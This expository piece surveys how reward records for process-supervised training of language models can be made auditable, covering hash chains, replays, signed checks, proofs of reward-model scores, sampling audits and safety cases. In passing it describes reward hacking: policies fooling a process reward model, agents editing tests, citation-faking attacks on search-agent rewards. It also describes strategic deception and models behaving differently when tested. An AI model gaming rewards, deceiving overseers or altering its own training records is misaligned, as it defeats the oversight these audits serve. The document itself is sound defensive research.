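| Execution status | Ran, failed, timed out, skipped or cached | A default reward |
| Raw verdict | Pass, fail or none, with the critique or test output behind it | A test suite that passed because it contained no tests |
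| Conversion rule | The rule, its version and the number it produced | A final result copied onto every step |
| Training update | Update number, advantage, and hashes of the model before and after | A step that the software left out or used twice |
| Write access | The accounts and programs that could write or change the entry | A policy or training script that could edit its own rewards |

Different programs should fill in the first and third fields. The training software hashes what the policy wrote, and the checker hashes the text it received. If the training software computed both hashes from its own copy, they would match even if the checker had received only half the step.

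A reward record needs a field for execution status because a crash and a wrong rejection, which Xin counted separately, can produce the same score. A cached pass reuses an earlier verdict without a new check, so its entry should point to the original check.

The conversion rule can change during a run. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) trained a model to run a simulated clothes shop. Growth in the shop's assets made up 70 per cent of the official score. Growth was measured on a scale where 0 was the result of an operator who never acts and 1 was the result of the best scripted strategy, and anything below 0 counted as 0. The untrained model nearly always lost money, so its attempts scored alike and the first four updates taught it nothing. From the fifth update, the training reward counted negative growth scores down to −2. A growth score of −1 therefore contributed 0 to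 the reward in the fourth update and −0.7 in the fifth. Anyone who plotted the rewards without knowing the rule had changed might have thought the model had got worse.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) offers a usable format for recording training updates. Liu trained small networks on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and logged each update with its number, a hash of the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) and hashes of the network before and after. An early version of the log also hashed an annotation that had no effect on training, so two identical runs could get different hashes, and Liu removed the annotation from the hash. Reward records may work better with two hashes, one of the whole entry to detect any change and one of only the parts that affect training to compare runs.

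### The notebook log, rewritten

The log for the notebook problem contained 1, 1, 1, 1. Here it is in the new form, with some invented details. An arithmetic checker, version 2.3, had five seconds for each step and received only the line being checked. The conversion rule gave 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and 1 for no verdict. The checking service wrote the hash of the input it received, the status, the verdict and the supporting output. The training software wrote the rest, including its own hash of the policy's text. Neither could change the other's entries. "Matches" means the two hashes agree.

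| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's text | 12 × 15 = 180 | 180 − 36 = 144 | 144 ÷ 9 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| Hash of the input received | matches | matches | matches | matches |
| Execution status | ran | ran | timed out | ran |
| Raw verdict | pass | pass | none | pass |
| Supporting output | recalculated 180 | recalculated 144 | none | recalculated 32 |
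| Rule applied | pass → 1 | pass → 1 | no verdict → 1 | pass → 1 |
| Step credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage in update 41 | +2.31 | +1.73 | +1.15 | +0.58 |

The advantages assume the same second rollout, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reader can now calculate an execution coverage of 75 per cent and rerun the one missing check. The entry also records that the checker saw one line at a time, so the three passes don't show that the steps were relevant. The checker would also have passed the irrelevant calculation "180 − 9 = 171", and the entry would have been just as complete.

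Separate fields also let software search for combinations that should never occur, such as a timeout with a verdict, or a credit that doesn't follow from the rule. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such audits in a training run across 147 environments. Every one to three days, the developers extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, including every tool result, reward, error and reason for stopping. They looked for sessions with two final results, results that arrived after the session had ended, and rewards that weren't finite numbers. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant a constant answer could earn that score. A default reward for step checks would probably produce a similar cluster.

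Even these developers did not rely on scores alone. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the work that the grader had scored and examined what it did. They also confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

### Five grades of assurance

The entries so far have been true. Suppose someone replaces "timed out, none" at step 3 with "ran, pass" to make the record look better. The table compares how five kinds of record would handle this change and an invented pass for the wrong step "144 ÷ 9 = 18". The comparison is inferred from how each kind works.

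| Kind of record | False pass for 144 ÷ 9 = 16 | False pass for 144 ÷ 9 = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | Not detected | Not detected |
| Hash-chained log | Detected only if the change came after an outsider had received the latest hash | The same |
| Replayable record | Not detected, because a rerun also passes the step | Detected, because a rerun fails the step |
| Record signed by a separate checking service | Detected, because the service never signed a pass | Detected for the same reason |
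| Cryptographic proof of a reward model's score | Not detected, because the developer can produce the proof later | Detected if the model gives the step a low score |

In a hash chain, every hash also covers the one before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \parallel \text{entry}_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data. A change to entry 3 changes $h_3$ and every later hash. Liu tested this by altering the first reward in a copy of a 100,000-decision log, and the checking program rejected the copy at the first entry. The test was easy because Liu left the old hashes in place, whereas someone who controls the whole log can recompute them all. To detect that, an outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest hash from before the change.

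A chain protects whatever the software wrote, including anything false. Liu therefore distinguishes three kinds of evidence. An intact chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, a successful replay shows that the same actions lead to the same results, and a provenance check shows that each decision traces back to the source it cites. An audit must include all three to pass under Liu's definition. Liu states that passing does not imply that the logger was honest.

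Even an accurate log can mislead. In one of Liu's experiments, software extracted rules from a network's behaviour and then forced the network to follow them during training. The hash chains and replays were all valid, but 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from choices the rules had forced, and the software never withdrew a rule. An auditor who checked only for tampering would have accepted those observations as independent support for the rules.

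The paper's title comes from a related result. The rules extracted from two networks agreed in all 77 situations covered by both sets, but the networks chose the same action in only 51 per cent of new situations, about the rate expected by chance. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that a record would pass another. Liu studied only two small control tasks, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but the distinction between altered and untrue records doesn't depend on those figures.

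### Replays and signatures

Replay requires the developer to preserve everything that could affect the result. For each episode in the shop simulation, Raghuvanshi and colleagues store a *run manifest* with the source code version and hashes of the packaged software, the starting data, and the calibration file used in scoring. The simulator does not start if the starting data have changed, and the grading program fails an episode if the calibration file doesn't match. The manifest only records the code version and the software hash, so an auditor has to check those.

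Replaying the same sequence of actions reproduces the shop's accounts byte for byte, and an automated test confirms this for every published version. Each kind of random event uses its own sequence of random numbers, so one extra action doesn't change unrelated events later.

The grading also gives a score of zero when a file is missing or corrupt, so a zero alone would not show whether there was a technical fault or the agent gave up. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues evaluated existing models, they excluded and reran episodes that had failed because of technical faults, but kept those in which the agent gave up.

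Language-model judges are harder to replay because random sampling and small numerical differences between machines can change their verdicts on the same input. Liu required replayed numbers to match exactly but did not test this on different hardware. Suppose a judge repeats its verdict 97 per cent of the time. In 1,000 reruns, an auditor should expect about 30 mismatches even if every entry is true. Sixty mismatches would suggest a problem with the log, but no single mismatch would show that an entry was false. The developer therefore has to store the judge's original output as well as its settings.

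A replay also shows only what the checker concludes now, not whether it ran during training. To establish that it ran, someone must vouch for the record. A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular piece of data. *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, proposes signed, hash-chained records for runs of AI models. An outsider can verify a record without the developer's software, using a program that recomputes every hash instead of trusting the ones in the file. But the software that runs the model also signs the record, and Cardillo acknowledges that this software could sign a valid record of events that never happened, or leave events out before signing.

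A separate checking service would provide better evidence if it held a signing key that the training software couldn't reach. It would have to run the check itself, because a service that signs whatever it receives can confirm only that it received it. It should also number its checks. Otherwise the training software could submit a step several times and keep only the most favourable verdict. Even if the service worked correctly, its records wouldn't show whether the text came from the policy or whether the update used the verdict, so an auditor would still have to compare them with the training software's records.

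Existing provenance standards supply some of this structure. W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from, distinguishes entities, activities and agents. In a reward record, the step and the verdict are entities, the check is an activity and the checker is an agent. In the in-toto framework for software production, each stage signs hashes of what it received and what it produced, so an auditor can check whether one stage's output matches the next stage's input. The same comparison would catch a truncated step. SLSA, a security framework for software builds, requires at its highest build level that the build steps have no access to the signing key. Similarly, the training software should have no access to the checking service's key.

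### Proving that a reward model produced a score

A developer may not want to show anyone the reward model, and an outsider may not trust the developer to run it honestly. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system for this situation. It lets a provider prove that a particular reward model gave a particular score without publishing the model. The prototype scores complete responses, but a model that scores partial solutions could use the same approach. It works like this:

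1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The verification program and the numerical settings get public identifiers.
2. Each request gets its own identifier, a hash that covers the requester, the prompt, the response and a random number, among other things.
3. The provider runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and lists every operation in order.
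4. The provider proves that each operation is correct.
5. The provider proves that the weights in the calculation are the ones behind the commitment.
6. The provider packages the score, the proofs and the identifiers. An auditor can check the package without running the model or seeing all its weights.

Most of the work in step 4 concerns matrix multiplication. To prove that $C = AB$, the system converts each matrix into a polynomial that reproduces the matrix's entries when its inputs are zeros and ones. It then tests the equation

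$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_k \tilde A(u,k)\,\tilde B(k,v)$$

at randomly chosen values of $u$ and $v$. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points. A random test will therefore almost certainly expose the error. For operations such as exponentials, the system uses tables and proves that each pair of input and output appears in the right table.

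The proof must cover the identifiers. In a comparison on two small models, Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of the calculation and swapped the request, the model commitment, the settings, the verification program or the order of operations. The proof stayed valid each time, and an old proof was also accepted when they reused it. Their own system rejected all of these attempts, as well as all 13 attacks in each of three tests on larger models. The same principle applies to simpler records: if a signature covers the verdict but not the checker's version, someone can change the version without invalidating the signature.

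These proofs take a lot of computing time. The table gives the average time per score in seconds, over one to five runs on a machine with one A100 graphics processor.

| Reward model | Text length | Running the model | Proving the weights match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 tokens | 1.3 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 6.9 | 55.4 | 94.3 |
| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 5.6 | 94.3 | 122.9 |
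| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 11.1 | 154.6 | 206.1 |

An auditor can check a package in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The provider can also post a statement on a blockchain for about 217,000 gas, the unit in which networks such as Ethereum charge for computation. But the blockchain verifies only part of the proof and can't replace the auditor.

The training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* called its checking program almost 200,000 times. At these speeds, one machine would need 115 to 476 days to prove that many reward-model scores. It could prove a random sample of 1,000 in 14 to 57 hours. Liao and colleagues suggest instead accepting scores provisionally and demanding a proof only when someone disputes one.

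The proof also leaves two gaps. First, it applies to a rounded version of the model, which agreed with the original about which of two responses was better in 93.5 to 99 per cent of comparisons. A developer who trained on the original's scores would therefore hold proofs of slightly different numbers. Second, and more important for step rewards, the proof begins after the software has converted the text into the numbers the model processes. If the software cut off the step before that conversion, the proof would still be valid, so the developer needs separate evidence of what the model received.

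### Valid records of wrong verdicts

None of these grades proves that the verdict was right. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy that received high scores from the Skywork PRM but solved almost none of the problems. A cryptographic proof would have confirmed only that the PRM gave those scores.

Replay has the same limit. An early version of the shop simulation scored attendance by dividing the periods an agent attended by the periods it played, instead of by all the periods in the task. An agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks, and a replay would have reproduced that score every time. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found such flaws by auditing 756 trials and searching the code for loopholes.

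More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what the training software observes is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts. For example, if a checker passes two different answers and only one is right, the log looks the same whichever one that is. Their remedy adds information from audits that establish whether some of the responses are correct. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the number of correct responses.

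A reward record should leave room for later audits, each with its own checker, input and verdict. The developer should add these to the original entry without overwriting it, because the policy learned from the original credit.

### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Keeping every input can take a lot of space, because many step checkers reread all the earlier steps each time. For a rollout with 100 steps of equal length, separate copies of every input would take about 50 times as much space as the rollout. The developer can instead store the rollout once, with a 32-byte hash of each input. An auditor can then rebuild the input the checker should have received and compare its hash with the stored one. A mismatch would show that something had gone wrong, but by then the actual input might be lost. It would be safer for the software to compare the hashes during training and save the actual input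 whenever they differ.

An elaborate log format may save no more space than ordinary compression. Liu's logs for the pole-balancing task took up 61.3 megabytes, which ordinary compression reduced to 12.3 and a specially designed lossless format reduced to 13.4.

Rollouts may contain personal data, and human labellers may not want their names in a permanent record. Cardillo's format lets a developer remove an entry's content but keep its hash, so the chain remains intact. When the developer distributes the record as a bundle, a separate file shows how many entries have had their content removed. But a hash protects short content poorly. If an entry contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Hashing the content together with a secret random value prevents this, and Liao and colleagues include such a value in their request identifiers for that purpose.

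Commercial secrecy requires a similar division. Raghuvanshi and colleagues withhold their simulator and evaluation tasks so that nobody can train on them, but release the scoring program and ten sample episodes with their final accounts. Outsiders can confirm that each score follows from the accounts, but not that the simulator produced those accounts. A developer could publish the execution statuses, verdicts and conversion rule for a training run and keep the steps and the checker private. Readers could then calculate execution coverage and recompute every step credit, but would have to take the verdicts on trust.

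A reviewer bound by confidentiality could test some of those verdicts. The developer would give the reviewer the latest hash of the log before the reviewer chose entries at random and reran their checks. If the developer knew the selection before handing over the hash, it could repair just those entries. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all accurate, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all entries are false. A log of 200,000 entries could still contain almost 2,000 false ones.

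## Which claims can reward records support in a training report or safety case?

A reviewer who finds no false entries in a reward log has learned that the log is accurate, but the steps it records may still be wrong. A developer may also want to make stronger claims, such as that the policy never exploited the checker or that the finished model is safe, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

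| Claim | Records needed | Further evidence needed | Where the inference first breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward rose | Step credits for every update, with the conversion rule then in force | The mix of tasks at each stage | The rule, the checker or the share of default rewards changed during the run |
| Checks ran on 90% of credited steps | Execution statuses and input hashes | Signatures from a separate checking service | The checker ran, but on the wrong text |
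| 99% of credited steps were correct | The steps, their context and the verdicts | A definition of "correct", and an independent recheck of a random sample | The recheck misses the same errors as the original check |
| The policy did not exploit the checker | Steps and verdicts from early and late in training | A checker that never influenced training, and a deliberate search for tricks | Nobody looked for the trick that the policy found |
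| The model's reasoning is sound | The same steps and verdicts | Results on new tasks, and evidence that the written steps reflect the computation | The model reached its answers in some way that the steps don't describe |
| The system is safe | All of these, as one part of a larger case | Hazard analysis, tests of the finished system, and controls on its use | A model can reason soundly towards a harmful goal |

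A complete log and a good recheck can settle the first three claims, because they concern events in the training run. The other three need evidence from outside the log.

A developer has to argue for each claim separately, because a stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. The small models that Zhang trained on weak programming tests apparently did not exploit those tests, yet many of the programs that earned a reward were wrong. Conversely, even if 99 per cent of credited steps are correct, the remaining 1 per cent may be the beginning of an exploit that spreads in the next hundred updates.

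### From records to a safety case

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Many write them in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which a *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* points to data or results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a template for frontier AI that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

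A developer who attached a reward log to the claim "training rewarded only sound steps" would make the same mistake. A more careful version might look like this:

- **Claim:** at least 99 per cent of the credited steps were arithmetically correct.
- **Argument:** a random sample represents all the credited steps, and an independent reviewer would notice an arithmetic error.
- **Evidence:** the log, the sampling procedure and the reviewer's results.
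- **Assumption:** the log contains every credited step.

The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), includes explicit assumptions in its definition of an assurance argument. Goal Structuring Notation has symbols for a claim with a statement of confidence and for a goal that still lacks support, so a developer can publish an unfinished case without hiding the gaps.

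Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to safety cases from Ryan Greenblatt, who believes that writing them makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case should be a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share his worry about "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the developer has already made.

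Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe how developers could collect that evidence during reinforcement learning. Their method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: set the scope, state the safety requirements, plan the training and tests, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The developers log their design choices, including the reward function, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see. If the model fails verification, the developers return to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues advise assuming that the reward shows little more than whether the model is learning and whether learning has levelled off.

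Reward scores can do more in an argument designed around them. In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, about hypothetical models that might be capable of sabotage. One sketch aims to show that a training environment doesn't encourage *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to create a false belief because of what will follow from it. The experiment would go like this:

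1. The developer gives the model private notes that the reward model never sees, and adjusts the model until it is deceptive in between 10 and 90 per cent of its attempts.
2. A weaker model reads the notes and classifies each attempt as deceptive or not.
3. The developer compares the average rewards of the two classes.
4. The developer sorts the notes into clusters and checks whether any kind of deception earns more than the average honest cluster.
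5. Training continues, and the developer checks whether deception becomes rarer.

For this argument, the step credit matters more than the verdict. A policy learns from a mistaken reward just as it does from a justified one, so the developer should include default rewards and checker errors in the comparison. Someone estimating how many steps were correct would have to separate them out.

The sketch depends on three assumptions. The first is that the model was not consistently deceptive before this stage of training. The second is that if the environment rewarded hidden deceptive reasoning, it would also reward such reasoning in the notes. The third is that any change that makes the model more deceptive in use would also be visible during training. Anthropic considers these assumptions plausible but not certain. It adds that a model that was deceptive 1 per cent of the time at the start might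 stay that way if the rewards were neutral towards deception. All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, but the assumptions are stated explicitly, so readers can challenge each one.

Anthropic also says that, as a general rule, developers should not train against measurements that a safety case will need, unless the case is designed to account for that training. A developer can easily break this rule without noticing, as the accidental grading of private reasoning shows.

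### How to record a doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a *defeater*. For example, the possibility of unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record such doubts inconsistently. They propose a standard card that covers who raised the doubt, how they discovered it, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and what anyone has done about it.

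Here is an invented card for a training run with 1,000 credited steps, 250 of which have no verdict. It uses some of the proposed entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The checker returned no verdict on 250 credited steps |
| Discovery | An auditor counted the execution statuses after training |
| Affected claim | "A checker passed every credited step" |
| Severity | High, because the missing verdicts make the claim false as written |
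| Response | Rerun the 250 checks and limit the claim to what the checker found |
| Remaining risk | The checker may pass wrong steps, and the policy has already learned from the original credit |
| Status | Open until the reruns finish |

The card should stay in the file after someone resolves the doubt. Gohar and colleagues argue that an auditor can learn as much from rejected challenges and the replies to them as from accepted ones.

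A safety case can still hold when a doubt about it remains open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the status and severity of each doubt, or "defeater", and treats an unresolved one as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument at that point. One of its open defeaters is that an AI system might use strategies no human would think of. This seriously weakens an argument that the system lacks a dangerous ability, but it matters less to a case that relies mainly on controlling the system. Similarly, missing verdicts would badly undermine a case built on process supervision but would be a minor problem for one built on monitoring after release.

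### What 300 rechecked steps can show

Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim that 99 per cent of credited steps were correct. The auditor draws 300 steps at random from all the credited ones, including those credited by default, and a reviewer who had no part in the original checks finds no errors. If the true error rate were $\epsilon$, the chance of this result would be $(1-\epsilon)^{300}$. The largest error rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is

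$$\epsilon_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The reviewer found no errors, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of credited steps were wrong. If the reviewer had found one error, that limit would have been about 1.6 per cent.

This limit assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the limit rises to about 2 per cent, and if the reviewer notices only a tenth, it rises to about 10 per cent. The audit provides no information about any kind of error that the reviewer always misses.

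The limit also applies to steps, not whole solutions. If every solution has ten steps, a 1 per cent error rate among steps could mean that 10 per cent of solutions contain a wrong step.

Errors often cluster, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the auditor draws 30 rollouts and checks all ten steps of each. If a fault affects either every step of a rollout or none of them, the auditor has examined 30 independent cases instead of 300, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. Real errors fall between this extreme and full independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures within groups of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, although the shared difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. At that correlation, 300 checks drawn from complete groups would be equivalent to roughly 64 independent ones. It is better to draw each step from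 a different problem.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare errors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 credited steps are wrong, and all 100 are among the 2,000 longest steps, where the checker tends to fail. A random sample of 300 steps has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the auditor suspects long steps and samples only from those 2,000, 59 steps are enough for a 95 per cent chance. That targeted sample would suggest an error rate of about 5 per cent, which is right for the longest steps but 50 times too high for the whole log. An auditor therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a targeted one to find rare errors.

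Imrie and colleagues found such a difference with a simulated delivery vehicle. The verification team tested the vehicle from random starting positions and then from positions near an obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal before running out of energy | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 time steps | 15.51 | 23.48 |
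| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every requirement in the random tests but missed two in the targeted ones. With 250 trials, the shortfall in reaching the goal could be due to chance. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones is more striking, and it did not appear in the random tests.

The original requirement was that the vehicle would not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps, but the team measured an average. The average was 15.51, yet the vehicle could still have spent well over 20 time steps in an unsafe zone on many missions. A developer makes the same mistake by using an average score to support a claim about every credited step.

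### "No attacks found" in how many cases?

Claims that a policy did not exploit its checker often rest on a search that found nothing. Suppose a developer reports that no agent edited its tests in 100,000 rollouts. If the agents had permission to edit the tests in only 40 of those rollouts, the other 99,960 are irrelevant. Zero edits in 40 independent opportunities is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2 per cent, by the same formula as before.

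*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audits rewards for search agents, models that look up documents and cite passages from them. It counts opportunities to cheat by making a dishonest change to a stored attempt and recalculating the reward. The attack succeeds if the reward doesn't fall. One attack replaces a citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved, another cites a passage that doesn't exist, and a third deletes the record of the agent's searches.

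An attempt is eligible only if the change introduces a new violation. If the agent had cited a passage it never retrieved, its reward already includes the penalty, so adding another such citation would be a poor test. Liu and colleagues also count questions instead of attempts. Their 800 stored attempts covered 600 different questions, of which 593 were eligible for all three attacks.

Fake citations and deleted searches never succeeded against the original reward. Zero successes in 593 independent cases puts the success rate below 0.50 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for these attacks on this kind of data. Citing an unretrieved passage succeeded in 6.66 per cent of cases when the researchers chose the passage with the highest reward from up to eight candidates. A stronger penalty for such citations reduced the observed rate to zero, again with an upper limit of 0.50 per cent.

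Adding more penalties made the reward easier to attack, with a success rate of 3.37 per cent. In one stored example, replacing an honest citation with a dishonest one raised the original reward by 0.81375. A penalty of 1.2 for the dishonest citation turned that gain into a loss of 0.38625. But the larger set of rules had also penalised the honest citation by 0.8, because it wasn't on the benchmark's list of supporting passages. Replacing it removed that penalty, so the attack produced a net gain of 0.41375. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward with more checks is safer.

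These tests show what the reward would favour, not what a policy learns to do. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the stronger penalty, the penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 attempts. Those attempts belonged to seven groups, and in two of them the comparison within the group cancelled the penalty's effect. The trained model cited passages more accurately than one trained with the original reward. But it cited unretrieved passages seven times in 3,840 test answers, while the other model never did. Seven cases are too few to show that the stronger penalty made such citations more common.

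A claim about exploitation should specify which tricks the developer looked for, how many independent cases made each one possible, and the upper limit that follows. It should also specify whether the developer tested the reward or observed the policy.

### Writing the claim down

Researchers have proposed standard ways to report this kind of information. Gupta and Joshi recommend a protocol, whose main items are these:

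| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its identity, version, settings and coverage, with the grader for the final evaluation listed separately |
| Checker errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, results of deliberate attacks, and the rate of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the one used for training, the final and best versions of the model, and the variation between runs |
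| Evaluation | Results for more than one model family, comparisons with random rewards, and tests newer than the model's training data |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, not only how often the substitute answers are |
| Data and release | Audited reference answers, and the checker's verdicts and code |

The item on substitute answers matters because the accuracy of the answer key and the accuracy of the rewards can be far apart. One study that Gupta and Joshi describe used a model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37 per cent of these keys were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key and so were still marked wrong.

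The protocol would reveal many of the problems with unreliable checkers. But it doesn't cover which reward the software gave when a check returned no verdict, so a report on step rewards should also include that default reward and the share of credited steps that received it.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a broader document for systems that developers keep updating. Its six sections cover basic details of the system, the purpose of the reward, the people and organisations affected, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Developers would explain how they measure each part of the reward and when those measurements are valid, list known cases of reward hacking, and log changes with the reasons for them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents these reports as documentation that regulators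 could use to evaluate a system.

A Reward Report would document why a developer changed the conversion rule mid-run, and the protocol would give the checker's error rates before and after the change. Neither replaces the individual reward records, which are needed to calculate those rates.

Here is a sentence that a training report might contain:

> Process supervision ensured that the model was rewarded only for sound reasoning.

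With suitable records and an audit, the developer could replace it with this (the figures are invented):

> The software credited 1.2 million steps. The arithmetic checker passed 97 per cent of them, and the other 3 per cent received credit by default after a timeout. An independent reviewer rechecked 300 credited steps, chosen at random from different problems, and found no arithmetic errors. If the reviewer missed none, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of credited steps contained an arithmetic error. No one tested whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answers.

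The new version is longer and less impressive, but a reader could check every sentence, and it no longer claims that supervision "ensured" anything.

The law can require such documents. Feakins and colleagues give the example of Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which require safety cases in the energy industry. They note that frontier AI doesn't yet have well-established regulations and standards from which developers could derive detailed safety requirements. Gilbert and colleagues discussed a draft of the European Union's AI law that called for documentation suited to a system's risks, and a Canadian rule that requires a risk assessment before the government buys an automated system. They objected that such frameworks are often written as if the system won't change. A record that describes only the final reward function would have this weakness, because it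 would leave out the rules that shaped the model earlier in training.

### Are tests of the finished model enough?

If a developer claims only that a model solves 80 per cent of a certain kind of problem, a good test on new problems can support the claim without training records, because people will use the finished model. In Zhang's experiment, held-out tasks gave a much better picture of the models than their training rewards did.

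Safety claims usually cover situations that nobody has tested. Feakins and colleagues compare frontier AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because test aircraft haven't crashed. They criticise AI safety cases that rely only on the absence of bad behaviour in tests at the time of release. They also object to separate safety cases for each training stage, because the stages affect one another. On this view, reward records belong in one branch of a case that covers the whole life of the system.

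Training records also help testers decide what to examine. The delivery vehicle would have passed the random tests, and the verification team found the weakness because it chose a risky starting position. If a reward log shows that the checker timed out mostly on long proofs, testers know to examine the model's long proofs.

The case for records is strongest if a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's sketches assume that developers can't rule this out for some future models. Such a model could perform well in every test while keeping habits that training had rewarded. A log of what training rewarded would be evidence of how those habits could have formed, though not proof that the model had acquired them. The model couldn't change that evidence by behaving well later, provided it had no write access to the log.

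### Does full provenance cost too much?

Most claims don't require full provenance for every step, with a cryptographic proof of each score and a separate copy of each input, which would sometimes take too much computation and storage. Three hashes and a few short codes add a little over 100 bytes per step, or just over 1 gigabyte for ten million steps. If a person needs five minutes to recheck a step, an audit of 300 steps takes 25 hours.

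Published figures on the time and money needed for better checking vary widely. In Gupta and Joshi's system, adding a language model to a rule-based checker improved results by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7 per cent. Another automated process repaired nine of eleven programming tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60 in total. In the MBPP experiment, an audit of only 16 sample programs per task could predict where the weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. These figures cover checking rather than record-keeping, so they address the objection only indirectly. Engineers would also need time to connect the checkers, the training software and the log, which could easily cost more than the storage.

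The developer can decide how much to record based on the claim it wants to make. To report execution coverage, it needs an execution status for every credited step. To report an error rate, it also needs the stored steps and a reliable reviewer. A developer that can't record execution status can still publish the reward curve, but has no basis for saying that each step was checked.
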